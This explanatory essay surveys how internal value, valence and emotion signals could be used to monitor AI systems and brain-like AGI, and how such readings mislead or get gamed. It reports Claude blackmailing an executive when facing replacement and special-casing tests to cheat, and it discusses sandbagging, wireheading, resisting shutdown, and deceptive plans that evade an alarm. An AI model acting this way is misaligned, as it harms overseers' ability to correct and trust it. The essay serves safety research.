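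One of these neurons, number 1517 in layer 5, peaked when the model found the key step in a problem and dipped when it made a mistake. But the overall relationship was weak. In one model, the correlation between the probe's ranking of the paragraphs and the true ranking averaged 0.28 across all layers, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. That figure excludes paragraphs whose error was between −0.3 and +0.3. An overseer couldn't exclude them, because identifying those paragraphs requires already knowing the error, which the probe is supposed to estimate. Excluding only errors between −0.1 and +0.1 lowered the correlation to 0.15.

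Even an imprecise signal can help choose between options. When the prediction-error probe picked the best of four candidates for each paragraph, three models solved an average of 72.3% of the problems in MATH500, a set of maths questions, compared with 66.1% when the candidates were picked at random.

### Switching the neurons off

A probe can read information that the model never uses. To test whether the model used the value neurons, Xu and colleagues set 1% of the neurons in a single layer to zero and reran the model on MATH500. They repeated this in four different layers.

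| Neurons set to zero | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |
| Random neurons | 74.6% |
| Neurons most useful to a probe that predicts the next word | 76.4% |
| Neurons with the largest weights | 71.6% |
| Neurons ranked highest by Wanda, a method for shrinking models | 65.8% |

Accuracy fell to 37.0% when the researchers removed the value neurons in layer 2, and to 1.2% when they removed those in layer 5.

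They also checked whether the model had simply stopped working. After losing its value neurons in layer 2, it did much worse on tests of reasoning but about as well as before on tests of factual recall, which ask for facts the model has memorized:

| Test | Type | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
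| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

Xu and colleagues take this as a hint that the neurons are specifically related to reward. But solving a maths problem takes many more steps than recalling a fact. Suppose removing the neurons added a 1% chance of error to each step. A one-step answer would avoid such errors 99% of the time, but a 60-step solution would avoid them only about 55% of the time (0.99⁶⁰). General damage could therefore produce much the same pattern even if the neurons had nothing to do with value. A fairer comparison would use reasoning and recall tasks with the same number of steps.

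Xu and colleagues claim "causal evidence" in their abstract but describe the results as preliminary in the main text. They list two problems that they haven't ruled out. A probe trained on different answers from the same model might select different neurons. The value neurons might also overlap with neurons that carry unusually large numbers, and removing those could harm the model whatever they represent. The researchers also removed four other groups of neurons in layer 2, chosen for unusual features of this kind. The most harmful of these removals reduced MATH500 accuracy by 9.4 percentage points, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons, which makes the possible overlap less worrying but doesn't rule it out. They credit an independent replication by Nell Watson with improving their understanding of the results, but don't report its findings. They also haven't tested any model with more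 than 32 billion parameters.

Removing the value neurons made a language model worse at maths, which could happen for many reasons. Forcing valence to a negative value in a brain-like AGI would be a clearer test, because Byrnes's theory predicts specifically that the AGI would drop its current thought.

### Expected correctness is not a motive

The value probe learned to predict whether a grader would mark an answer correct, so a high reading doesn't show why the model is attempting the task. For example, if the reward depended only on a program passing its tests, an accurate probe would give a value near 1 whether the model repaired the program or quietly rewrote the tests.

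Found and built-in signals also get their labels from different sources. The researchers trained their probe to predict correctness, then used it to identify neurons that helped with the prediction. Those neurons might represent something related, such as how familiar the problem looks or how many steps it needs. Question length also predicted correctness well, which shows how easily a simple cue can stand in for expected success. The designers of a built-in output would at least know its training target.

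Xu and colleagues suggest a use that comes closer to detecting a motive. If a model's internal value is high but it then gets an easy question wrong, it may be underperforming on purpose, perhaps because it has recognized a test. They stress that nobody has tested this directly. Their early signal is weak, so most such mismatches would probably be ordinary mistakes, but an overseer could look for a model whose mismatches became much more common during safety tests.

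The study is relevant to a brain-like AGI mainly as a warning about unplanned signals. If value-like information can form in a network trained to predict text, it could also form in an AGI's world-model, separately from the valence signal its designers wrote.

### Emotion representations in Claude

Anthropic has found internal signals with a clearer effect on what a model does. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotions. They told the model to write about characters feeling the emotion but never to name it. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. This gave an emotion vector, a pattern of activity associated with that emotion. A reading measures how strongly the pattern is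 present while the model processes a particular word. The researchers take no position on whether Claude feels anything.

The patterns differed mainly in valence, used here in the psychologists' sense of how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is. Their positions on this scale correlated with people's ratings of the same emotions at 0.81.

The researchers asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, which ranged from "be trusted with something important to someone" to helping to defraud elderly people. The stronger the "blissful" pattern was when Claude read about an activity, the more Claude tended to prefer it, with a correlation of 0.71. For "hostile" the correlation was −0.74. The researchers then used a technique called steering, artificially adding a pattern while Claude read some of the options. Adding "blissful" raised an activity's score by an average of 212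 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players. On the usual version of that scale, if Claude had chosen two activities equally often, it would now choose the steered one about 77% of the time. Adding "hostile" lowered the score by 303 points.

This is closer to Byrnes's valence than Xu's value neurons are, because a stronger positive signal made Claude more likely to choose an option. But the experiment measured stated preferences between two written options, so it didn't show that Claude has a single signal that keeps or discards each of its thoughts.

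The results on harmful behaviour are a problem for monitoring valence alone. In one test, Claude played an email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The researchers used an early version of the model because the final version too often recognized the scenario as a test. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of attempts. Steering it slightly towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, and steering it by the same amount towards "calm" lowered it to zero. Yet steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Whether an emotion was pleasant or unpleasant was therefore a poor guide to the danger, while "desperate" and "calm" were much better guides. Steering away from "nervous" also increased blackmail, with the assistant calmly explaining why its plan was justified.

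The researchers found a similar pattern in coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% as they went from subtracting "desperate" to adding it. In one task, Claude had to add up lists of numbers faster than the computer could manage. It noticed that the tests used evenly spaced numbers, so it wrote a program that checked ten of them and then used a formula. The program would pass the tests but give wrong answers for many other lists.

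When the researchers added "desperate", Claude's written reasoning in this task showed no obvious sign of desperation. An overseer who read only the text would have seen a programmer looking for a clever shortcut. The internal reading would have provided extra information, although the researchers had put that signal there themselves. In an attempt without steering, the "desperate" reading rose as the tests kept failing and fell once the cheating solution passed. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that developers could monitor such readings during use and have a person review the output when one becomes extreme.

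Such a monitor would have to identify whose emotion it was reading. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" reading jumped when Claude read an email in which the executive begged a colleague to keep his affair private, before Claude had written any plan. The patterns follow whatever emotion is most relevant to the next few words, whether it belongs to the user, the assistant or a character in a story. The researchers found no pattern that reliably tracked one character's mood throughout a conversation. The patterns resemble the imagined feelings in Byrnes's theory more than the control signal, but unlike his imagined valence, they had a strong and direct effect on what Claude did next.

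Claude appears to have learned these patterns mostly from human writing, so a brain-like AGI wouldn't acquire them in the same way. Designers might instead give it innate reactions, such as an alarm response when a task is failing, and train a thought assessor to predict each one. The Claude results suggest that an overseer could learn more about the risk of cheating from a few outputs of this kind than from overall valence, but they can't show which reactions would matter in a system with different drives.

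### Readings of plans that never happen

OpenAI Five didn't use a model of the game to imagine possible futures, so its decoders predicted where the real game was heading. A brain-like AGI would also assign values to plans that it considered and then dropped. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, does something similar. One of its outputs suggests moves, and another estimates the value of the positions they lead to, most of which never appear on the board. Someone monitoring the value estimates would see readings for both good and bad ideas, and would need to know which move the program had chosen.

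Separate value outputs would also let designers test what drives a planning agent. Byrnes points out that they could leave one kind of reward out of the total and see what changed. Suppose an agent does its chores partly for task success and partly for approval. If the designers removed approval from the total, thoughts that appealed to the agent only because of approval should lose their appeal at once. Byrnes expects that such thoughts would still occur to the agent out of habit, but that it would drop them after considering them. If the agent kept seeking approval as before, something other than the value outputs would have to be driving its behaviour.

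One reader of Byrnes's post argued that an agent with a good world-model would adapt this quickly anyway after a change in its rewards. It could look ahead, see that approval no longer brought any reward, and plan accordingly. Psychologists run a similar test on mice by changing the reward at the end of a maze and seeing whether the mouse switches plans immediately or has to reach the end several times first. Byrnes didn't entirely agree, because "model-based" covers many different algorithms. The distinction matters for monitoring because an agent that works out the consequences afresh could change its behaviour before its learned value outputs adjusted. An experiment on such an agent would need to compare the readings with its choices both immediately after the change and after it had had time to learn.

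## How the readings can mislead without any gaming

The OpenAI Five decoder wrongly predicted a character's death, even though nobody had tried to fool it. A brain-like AGI's thought assessors would make mistakes like this even if the AGI had no interest in hiding anything.

How much a mistake matters depends on what the overseer wants to predict. If an AGI wrongly expects praise for a plan, the plan's high valence is still a good sign that the AGI will carry it out. Other errors weaken the link between a reading and the AGI's behaviour, and an overseer would find those harder to work around.

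### Wrong predictions in new situations

Suppose an assessor that predicts rule-breaking indicates that an AGI's plan will almost certainly break no rules. Byrnes asks whether anyone could trust that reading in a very powerful AGI. He answers that this is essentially the problem of inner alignment, which means getting a system's learned goals to match the ones its designers wrote into its rewards. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*, he calls an AGI inner-aligned if its value function's estimate for a plan agrees with the reward the plan would actually bring.

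The two problems are nearly equivalent because the AGI's goals and the overseer's readings come from the same learned predictors. An assessor has to extrapolate from past experience to judge a plan the AGI has never tried. If the value function extrapolates badly, the AGI wants the wrong thing, and the overseer's display contains the same mistake, so checking the display again won't reveal it. The equivalence isn't exact, because designers could train a separate monitoring output that happened to be right where the value function was wrong. But both would have learned from the same experiences, so they would often lack the same evidence.

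Byrnes argues that the value function is most likely to be wrong about new ideas, which are what a general intelligence is supposed to produce. The value function can only match pieces of a new thought to pieces of old ones. For example, an AGI that has always worked on its company's own servers might think of renting a server elsewhere. Its approval assessor has learned from people's good reactions to faster work (+1) and to extra servers (+0.6), so it gives the plan about +0.8. The overseers would object strongly, because they couldn't monitor the rented machine. The score is wrong because the assessor has never received a negative signal for anything similar, not because the AGI is hiding something from them.

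An assessor can also learn the wrong association from a familiar situation. In Byrnes's example, Tessa punches him in the stomach, but he mistakes her for her identical twin, Jessa, and afterwards feels nervous around Jessa. An AGI could make the same kind of mistake if its overseers approved of accurate reports and the longest reports happened to be the most accurate. The approval assessor might learn to predict approval from length, and would then give a high reading to a long report full of errors.

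Even a well-tested assessor could go wrong if the AGI revised its basic picture of the world. Byrnes imagines an AGI that is scrupulously helpful for seven years and then reads a philosophy book that convinces it that everything, even rocks, has a mind. When it applies its old values to its new beliefs, it may no longer value human lives above rocks, and seven years of accurate readings would not have shown that this change was coming.

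Testing can't cover the most important cases. *[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?* uses the term "distributional leap" for the shift from training to situations in which an AI could take over. Nobody can safely put an AI in such a situation to see whether its value function still works.

### KataGo's confidence in lost games

KataGo is a program that plays Go, a board game in which two players surround territory and capture each other's stones. One of its outputs is a value function that estimates its chance of winning, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to find KataGo's weaknesses. The opponent was weak enough to lose to human amateurs, but it learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture the ring.

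In the games it lost this way, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. In some games, the estimate swung wildly before settling on a loss. The opponent's estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident. On average, KataGo's predictions were less accurate than in its normal games until the last 40 to 50 moves.

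KataGo beats professional players, so its estimates must be good in most positions. An overseer who had checked them against thousands of normal games would have had good reason to trust a 99% estimated chance of winning. The opponent exploited the blind spot but didn't create it, and an AGI could run into a similar one just by doing something unusual. The overseer couldn't detect the problem by looking for low confidence, because KataGo was also highly confident in the positions it misjudged.

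Looking further ahead made KataGo's estimates more accurate in decisive positions, but the opponent still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move. A search that large can take over an hour per move.

Practice on the missed positions also helped for a while. KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08% of its practice games began with the trick already under way. The original opponent soon won almost no games, but after more training it won 47% of its games against the improved KataGo. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that further rounds of this practice didn't remove the weakness either. A new opponent won 56% of its games against a 2024 version of KataGo that examined 65,536 positions per move. These later results measure wins, not value estimates, but a program that keeps losing to the same trick is probably still misjudging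 the positions it produces.

### Training on the cases that matter

Assessors would make fewer mistakes if their training included more situations in which a wrong lesson leads to a wrong answer. These situations can be so rare that they have little effect on ordinary training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) gives the example of a mouse that should find the cheese in a maze but could do nearly as well by always going to one corner, because the cheese is usually there.

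Suppose, with invented numbers, that cheese earns a reward of 10 and is in the corner in all but 1 of 1,000 mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner earns an average of 9.99, so training does little to change its behaviour. The study proposes choosing training situations by regret, which is the highest reward possible in a situation minus the reward the system earns there. The mouse's regret is 0 in the ordinary mazes and 10 in the unusual one. Training on the situations with the highest regret would therefore keep returning to the unusual maze until the mouse learned to look for the cheese. For an AGI, this would work only in situations that the designers could build safely and score correctly.

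Designers could also train several copies of an assessor from different random starting points and treat disagreement between them as a warning. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents to find an object in a simplified maze, then tested what they did when colour and shape no longer pointed to the same object. The agents mostly detected the object through one colour channel, and changing only the random seed could change which features they preferred. Disagreement between copies could therefore reveal that they had learned different rules. But copies can also share a mistake, and so can different programs. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, learned the ring trick from the game records and used it to beat a different program, Leela Zero.

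Some errors come from missing information. Suppose one department welcomes changes to its log (+1) and another forbids them (−1), and the approval assessor has no information about which department the AGI is working for. If both cases are equally common, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is 0, which is wrong in both. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) compared a single shared value function with ones that took account of which environment they were in. The latter had smaller prediction errors through most of training on three simulated walking and running robots. They also did better late in training in 11 of 16 video games. Giving an assessor more context won't always help, but it takes little effort to try.

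### Knowing something without feeling it

Someone who has never taken cocaine can know that it produces intense pleasure and still feel little at the thought of taking it. Byrnes reports that this is true of him, and he attributes it to a difference in how the world-model and the assessors learn. The world-model can learn about cocaine from a neuroscience paper, but the assessors learn mainly from what the Steering Subsystem does, and reading a paper doesn't trigger the drug's effects. This would explain why people become addicted to cocaine by taking it and not by reading about it.

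Feelings can also contradict knowledge. A person who eats mushrooms and gets carsick a few hours later may be disgusted by mushrooms for years, even though they know the winding road made them sick.

Suppose an AGI considers publishing its customers' records. It has read about privacy scandals, and its world-model gives a 90% chance of fury (−1) and a 10% chance of indifference (0), so the expected reaction is −0.9. But it has never dealt with a furious customer, and its approval assessor outputs 0. An overseer might wrongly conclude that the AGI expects nobody to mind. The reading would still be a fair guide to what the AGI will do, because on Byrnes's account the assessors' estimates determine which plans the system carries out, even when its world-model contains the information that those estimates are wrong.

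If the AGI answers honestly, the overseer could look for such gaps by asking it what it expects to happen and comparing the answer with the reading. The designers could then let the AGI experience the missing outcome in a simulation. In this case, the AGI would face a furious customer and receive a real negative reward.

But Byrnes doesn't want to close the gap completely. A system that predicted its reward perfectly would discover that its most rewarding plan is to hack into its own Steering Subsystem and set the reward as high as possible. This is called wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains until they collapsed. An AGI that wanted to wirehead would also have a reason to stop people from interrupting it. Byrnes therefore thinks designers should prevent the valence assessor from learning how rewarding wireheading would be, even though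 learning this would make its predictions more accurate. At least one of the AGI's readings would then be wrong by design, and its overseers would need to know which one.

### When the critic and the actor disagree

Many reinforcement-learning agents have two learned parts, an actor that chooses what to do and a critic that is the value function. In the common type discussed here, the critic helps train the actor, but the actor doesn't use it when choosing a move, so the two can learn different things from the same rewards.

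In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues found a clear case in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

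They then checked what the critic had learned by running it on 950 images from different stages of the levels, some with a coin and some without. Its output was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference.

Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test whether the actor had learned the same goal as the critic. The critic's value was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, so an agent that followed its critic would have stopped there or come back. Instead, the agent ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. They conclude that the critic had learned something like "get to the wall" while the actor had learned "move right", so neither had learned to get the coin.

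Someone monitoring this agent's value output would have wrongly expected it to stop at the wall, and might also have mistaken the high value for a sign that it had found what its designers wanted it to.

Later studies have confirmed the agent's behaviour but have not tested for the disagreement. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) retrained the CoinRun agent and again found that it typically ignored a coin in the middle of the level. *CoinRun* (2023) trained its own version on 100,000 levels. That agent did 3.63% better than a baseline, but the study suggests it may just have become better at avoiding monsters and lava. Neither study tested the critic, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with the permeable wall. The evidence for the disagreement therefore comes from one type of agent in one game, although the result there was fully consistent.

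Related evidence suggests that actors and critics tend to learn different things. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate why with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The actor only needs to know whether to accept or reject the part in front of it. The critic has to predict the total reward, so it also needs to know things like how many parts are left.

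They measured the difference in agents trained on a set of video games that includes CoinRun. Some agents had one network that processed the image for both the actor and the critic, and others had a separate network for each. Compared with the shared network, the changes were:

| Information in the network | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
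| How much reward is to come | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent has just taken | +23% | −48% |

The separate critic contained about half as much information about the agent's actions, so it is poorly suited to predicting what the agent will do next. It also contained more information about which training level the agent was in. A critic that relies on recognizing training levels may give unreliable readings in an unfamiliar one.

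A brain-like AGI should have less of this problem, because valence would determine whether each thought survived. If the actor proposed running through the wall, the AGI would do it only if the critic valued the idea highly enough. The problem could return in habits, which may run without the value function, as they seemed to in Greenstreet's mice.

More varied training would reduce the disagreement if it taught both the actor and the critic the intended goal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much less likely to miss it. *Goal Misgeneralization* placed the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, and its agent could then find coins everywhere. But both results are for the actor, so they don't show whether the critic improved. The designers of an AGI would have to test the two separately. They could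 also track how often the AGI's actions differed from what its valence predicted, and stop relying on the readings if that rate rose.

### Readings that lag behind a change in reward

If designers change an AGI's rewards after it has been working for some time, the value function's readings will be out of date until the AGI has had enough new experience, because the function learned from the old rewards. In *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, Byrnes imagines that an alien removes a person's innate desire for the respect of people they admire. The person tells their friends a joke, and everyone laughs, but the person feels nothing. After a few more, they stop telling jokes. Later they may lose interest in seeing those friends. They may keep watching football for much longer, never having realized that they became a fan to fit in.

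Temporal-difference learning produces this delay because each update changes a value only by comparing it with the value one step later. Suppose an AGI has a three-step routine that used to earn a reward of 8, and that its designers have just reduced this reward to 0. With γ = 1, and with every update correcting the whole error, the AGI's values would change like this:

| Time since the change | When the plan occurs to the AGI | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
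|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Second run | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Third run | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth run | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fifth run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The idea keeps the same value for four runs, although it no longer leads to any reward. If each update corrected only half of the error, which is more realistic, its value would still be 7.5 on the fifth run.

During this period, an overseer who knew about the new rule might think that the change had failed. It would be more dangerous to think that the change had worked when it hadn't. If designers added a penalty for copying files to an outside server, the AGI might not show any aversion to the idea until it had tried it and received the penalty. Values would stay out of date longest for plans the AGI rarely carried out.

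Byrnes compares the delay to a car that responds slowly to its steering wheel. Retraining from scratch would be impractical, since he expects training an early AGI to take at least a year. With the separate value outputs he proposes, designers could remove a reward without delay by excluding its output from the total, or reduce it by giving the output a smaller weight.

This doesn't help with a new kind of reward, which has no trained output yet. One reader of the post recommended successor features, in which the system learns to predict how much of each listed event will follow, multiplies each amount by the event's current reward, and adds the results. Suppose a plan usually leads to two completed tasks and one file copied to an outside server. If a task is worth 4 and copying is worth 0, the plan's value is 2 × 4 + 1 × 0 = 8. If the designers then set a penalty of −10 for copying, the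 value immediately becomes 2 × 4 + 1 × (−10) = −2. The method works only for events the designers listed before training. Its predictions also depend on the AGI continuing to behave as it did under the old rewards.

### Unwanted thoughts that persist

Negative valence normally makes the system drop a thought, but Byrnes discusses an exception in *[Valence series] 3. Valence & Beliefs*. A parent whose child has missed a curfew imagines that the child has been injured, arrested or murdered. These thoughts all have negative valence, but the parent can't stop having them.

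Byrnes attributes this to involuntary attention, which restricts which thoughts are available. If someone's arm is extremely itchy, the itch signal acts on attention without going through the reward system. The person can drop a thought about the itch, but the replacement will also be about the itch, because almost no other thought fits the restriction. He thinks anxiety does the same thing, so each time the parent rejects an unpleasant thought, another one replaces it.

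An overseer could misread a long series of negative-valence thoughts about being shut down in two ways. Knowing that the AGI keeps thoughts with positive valence, they might conclude from the number of these thoughts that it wanted to be shut down. Or they might ignore the series because every reading was negative and the AGI dropped each thought within moments. But an AGI that returned to the subject 500 times in an afternoon would have had 500 chances to think of a way to prevent the shutdown, and that idea could have positive valence.

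To avoid this, the overseer would need to monitor how often a subject came up as well as how the AGI valued each thought. In an AGI, involuntary attention would come from rules in the Steering Subsystem, such as one that forces the system to attend to a low battery. The designers would have written those rules, so they could record each time one took effect. They could also add a time limit so that an alarm didn't hold the AGI's attention longer than needed. Identifying what the thoughts were about would be harder, and would require the word detectors Byrnes has proposed or something similar.

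Valence can also keep useful thoughts from coming up. Byrnes points out that people find it easy to think about how to open a coconut they want to eat, because the idea of the open coconut makes the search appealing. They find it much harder to look for reasons their own design might fail, because the thought of failure makes that search unappealing. He expects future AI systems to share this bias, although he thinks it may not matter much. For a monitor, it would mean that an AGI could sincerely overlook flaws in a plan it liked, and that its assessors would be evaluating an overly rosy version of the plan. A separate AI rewarded for finding flaws would have no reason to avoid looking for them, and its objections could become part of the thought that the assessors evaluate.

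### Too many false alarms

Even a very accurate alarm would be mostly wrong if dangerous thoughts were rare. Suppose an AGI has 1,000,000 thoughts, of which 100 are dangerous. An alarm detects 95% of the dangerous thoughts and goes off by mistake for 1% of the others:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous thoughts | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other thoughts | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
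| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or about 0.9%. In general, if p is the proportion of thoughts that are dangerous, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, then

proportion of alarms that are real = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

Raising the detection rate d hardly helps, because even if the alarm caught every dangerous thought, only 1% of alarms would be real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500.

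It would be hard to respond to so many alarms. If the system paused for each one, it would stop about once every 100 thoughts. If a person spent five minutes on each, reviewing them all would take about 840 hours. The overseers couldn't even tell from the number of alarms whether there was a problem. With no dangerous thoughts, they would expect 10,000 alarms instead of 10,094, and chance alone would typically move the total up or down by about 100, assuming the false alarms were independent of one another.

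A second check would help a great deal if it made different mistakes. If it had the same accuracy and examined only the thoughts that set off the first alarm, it would flag about 90 of the dangerous ones and 100 of the others, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be real. But if half of the first check's false alarms came from something that also triggers the second, perhaps stories about deceitful robots, about 5,050 false alarms would remain, and fewer than 2% of the alarms would be real. Two outputs of the same AGI would probably share many mistakes. A check that used a different kind of evidence, such as a record of what the AGI had done to its files, would be more useful.

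The overseers could also look for clusters of alarms. If they divided the million thoughts into blocks of 1,000, an ordinary block would have about 10 alarms. A block that contained all 100 dangerous thoughts would have about 104, and would be easy to spot. This works only if the AGI's dangerous thoughts come close together. If it spread the same 100 thoughts evenly over the million, only one block in ten would contain a dangerous thought, and none of the blocks would stand out. Innocent work could also produce clusters, for example if someone asked the AGI to study past cyberattacks.

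### The polygraph

People have tried to detect deceit from signals that are hard to control. A polygraph records breathing, blood pressure and sweating during questioning. In the most common test, the examiner compares a person's reactions to questions about a crime with their reactions to other uncomfortable questions, such as whether they have ever lied to someone who trusted them. Stronger reactions to the questions about the crime count as a sign of lying.

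A polygraph may measure sweating accurately, but the inference from arousal to deceit is weak, because an innocent person asked about a murder may sweat just from fear that nobody will believe them. An overseer would make a similar inference by treating a high alarm reading or a low approval reading as a sign of a dangerous plan.

The US National Research Council analysed 57 polygraph studies in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) and considered their quality well below what it wanted. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, the median accuracy was 0.86 in laboratory experiments and 0.89 in studies of real cases. The council thought accuracy in practice was almost certainly lower. It concluded that tests about a specific incident could detect lies at rates well above chance but well below perfection, at least among people who hadn't learned how to beat the test.

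The council was much more critical of using the polygraph to screen employees, because spies are rare. It considered 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies, and assumed an accuracy of 0.90. If the examiners set the test to catch 8 of the spies, 1,598 innocent people would also fail. If they made the test harder to fail, so that only 39 innocent people failed, 8 of the 10 spies would pass. The council judged the test too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on for security screening.

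William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar updated this review in 2019 for the most common type of test. They found that the quality of the research had changed little and that the council's main conclusions still stood.

The designers of a brain-like AGI would have an advantage over polygraph examiners, because they could replay a moment with one detail changed to see what had caused a reaction. Examiners can do something a little like this with a concealed-information test, in which they might name five possible murder weapons and see whether the suspect reacts most strongly to the real one. An innocent person who doesn't know which weapon the killer used has no reason to react more to it than to the others, however nervous they are. An overseer could likewise mention a secret server along with four invented ones and compare the AGI's readings. A stronger reaction to the real name would suggest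 that the AGI knew about the server, but the overseer could only run this test on a server they already knew about.

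## How the signals can be gamed

Gaming happens when some process favours thoughts or plans because their readings are wrong. The mistakes described so far would happen even without such a process. The AGI's training, its search for good plans and its choice of what to pay attention to can all favour misread thoughts or plans without the AGI intending it, although an AGI could also attack its signals deliberately.

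### Training against a reading

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, warned in 2022 that training an AI against a detector of unaligned thoughts makes such thoughts rarer but also favours ones that are harder to detect. "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability", he wrote. Overseers would run this risk if they reduced an AGI's reward whenever an alarm showed that it was considering deceiving them.

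For example, an alarm might detect 90 of every 100 deceptive thoughts. If training eliminated exactly those 90, the other 10 would remain and the alarm would never go off. Its detection rate would have fallen from 90% to zero, but the overseers would see a perfect safety record.

Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) that developers should train a system only on its final output, never on the methods they use to examine its reasoning, because they need those methods to detect misbehavior. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026) reviews experiments in which language models sometimes learned to evade monitors of their internal activity and sometimes became honest instead.

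Byrnes wants to keep open the option of basing rewards on an AI's beliefs, because a reward that depends only on visible behaviour can teach an AI not to get caught. In *Reward Function Design*, he argues that the human brain already bases some rewards on beliefs. Suppose innate circuits punished only the sight of a large spider. A person could end the punishment by closing their eyes, and would soon learn not to worry about spiders they can't see. To prevent this, the circuits also have to respond to the belief that a spider is nearby. He thinks compassion works similarly, because people feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away.

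### Separate learning for beliefs and desires

If Byrnes is right about compassion, the brain trains itself on readings of its own thoughts, yet people still have accurate beliefs about their friends. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (February 2026) explains how this might be possible. For language models, Byrnes accepts Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz's objection and considers the straightforward version of such training almost certainly a very bad idea. He argues that a brain-like design could avoid the most obvious failure because it learns beliefs and desires in different ways.

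Beliefs are in the world-model, which learns by predicting what the senses will report next and correcting its errors. Desires are in the value function, which learns from reward. As a deliberately oversimplified model, Byrnes treats desires as a weighted sum over the pieces of a thought:

value = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + …

Each b shows how active a concept is, and each w shows how much the AGI likes that concept. Prediction errors change the concepts, and rewards change the weights.

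Suppose an AGI considers a plan that combines two fully active concepts, "finish early", with a weight of +5, and "mislead the overseer", with a weight of 0. The plan's value is 5. The designers attach a detector to the second concept and subtract 10 from the reward whenever that concept is active. The value function gradually lowers the concept's weight to −10, so the plan's value falls to −5 and the AGI drops the plan. The detector continues to work because the concept's representation doesn't change. The AGI still needs it to predict what people do when someone misleads them.

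A system that used one training signal for everything could also avoid the penalty if training moved the concept "mislead the overseer" to neurons that the detector didn't read. The plan would keep its value of 5, and the alarm would not go off. Byrnes's design removes this direct incentive because the reward never adjusts the concepts that the detector reads.

The argument applies to any detector that turns internal activity into a number. Byrnes says the detector could even be a team of researchers who pause the AGI after each step and study it for a week. He also accepts that no sharp line separates a detector attached to a system from an extra output built into it, so the argument covers thought assessors too.

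But the argument is theoretical, and its evidence from the brain is indirect. One commenter could imagine the brain using such a scheme for moving objects from place to place, but doubted that it had one for anything as complicated as caring about other people's mental states. Byrnes calls the approach "not-obviously-doomed" and accepts that it may not be viable at all.

### Evasive plans that arise by chance

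On 13 February 2026, after a discussion with Rhys Gould, Byrnes added a correction saying he had oversimplified when he wrote that the detector doesn't create any training pressure that directly undermines its own accuracy. Suppose the world-model already contains two deceptive plans, one that triggers the alarm and one that doesn't. The reward won't create the second plan, and learning from prediction errors won't favour it. But if the AGI happens to think of the second plan and carries it out, the reward will train the AGI to repeat it.

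To continue the example with invented numbers, suppose an honest plan gets a reward of 3 and a deceptive one gets 5, minus a penalty of 10 if the alarm goes off. If the AGI has only ever tried deceptive plans that triggered the alarm, it will prefer honest plans. But suppose it produces 1,000 plans a day and 1 in 10,000 is deceptive in a way that the alarm misses. It will come up with such a plan about every ten days, and whenever it tries one, it will get a reward of 5 instead of 3.

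The AGI could also get there gradually, as Byrnes points out. If p is the chance that a deceptive plan triggers the alarm, then

average reward = 5 − 10p

A deceptive plan that always triggers the alarm earns −5, and one that triggers it half the time earns 0 on average. Both are worse than honesty, but the improvement from −5 to 0 could teach the AGI which features of a deceptive plan are less likely to trigger the alarm. Once the chance of triggering it falls below 20%, deception earns more than honesty.

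Byrnes still considers his design much less obviously doomed than the equivalent for language models, because the reward can't directly reshape the world-model to produce an evasive plan. That difference is reassuring only if evasive plans are rare. An AGI that could invent technologies would presumably be good at finding unusual solutions, and its world-model would contain much about how people deceive each other.

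### Later replies

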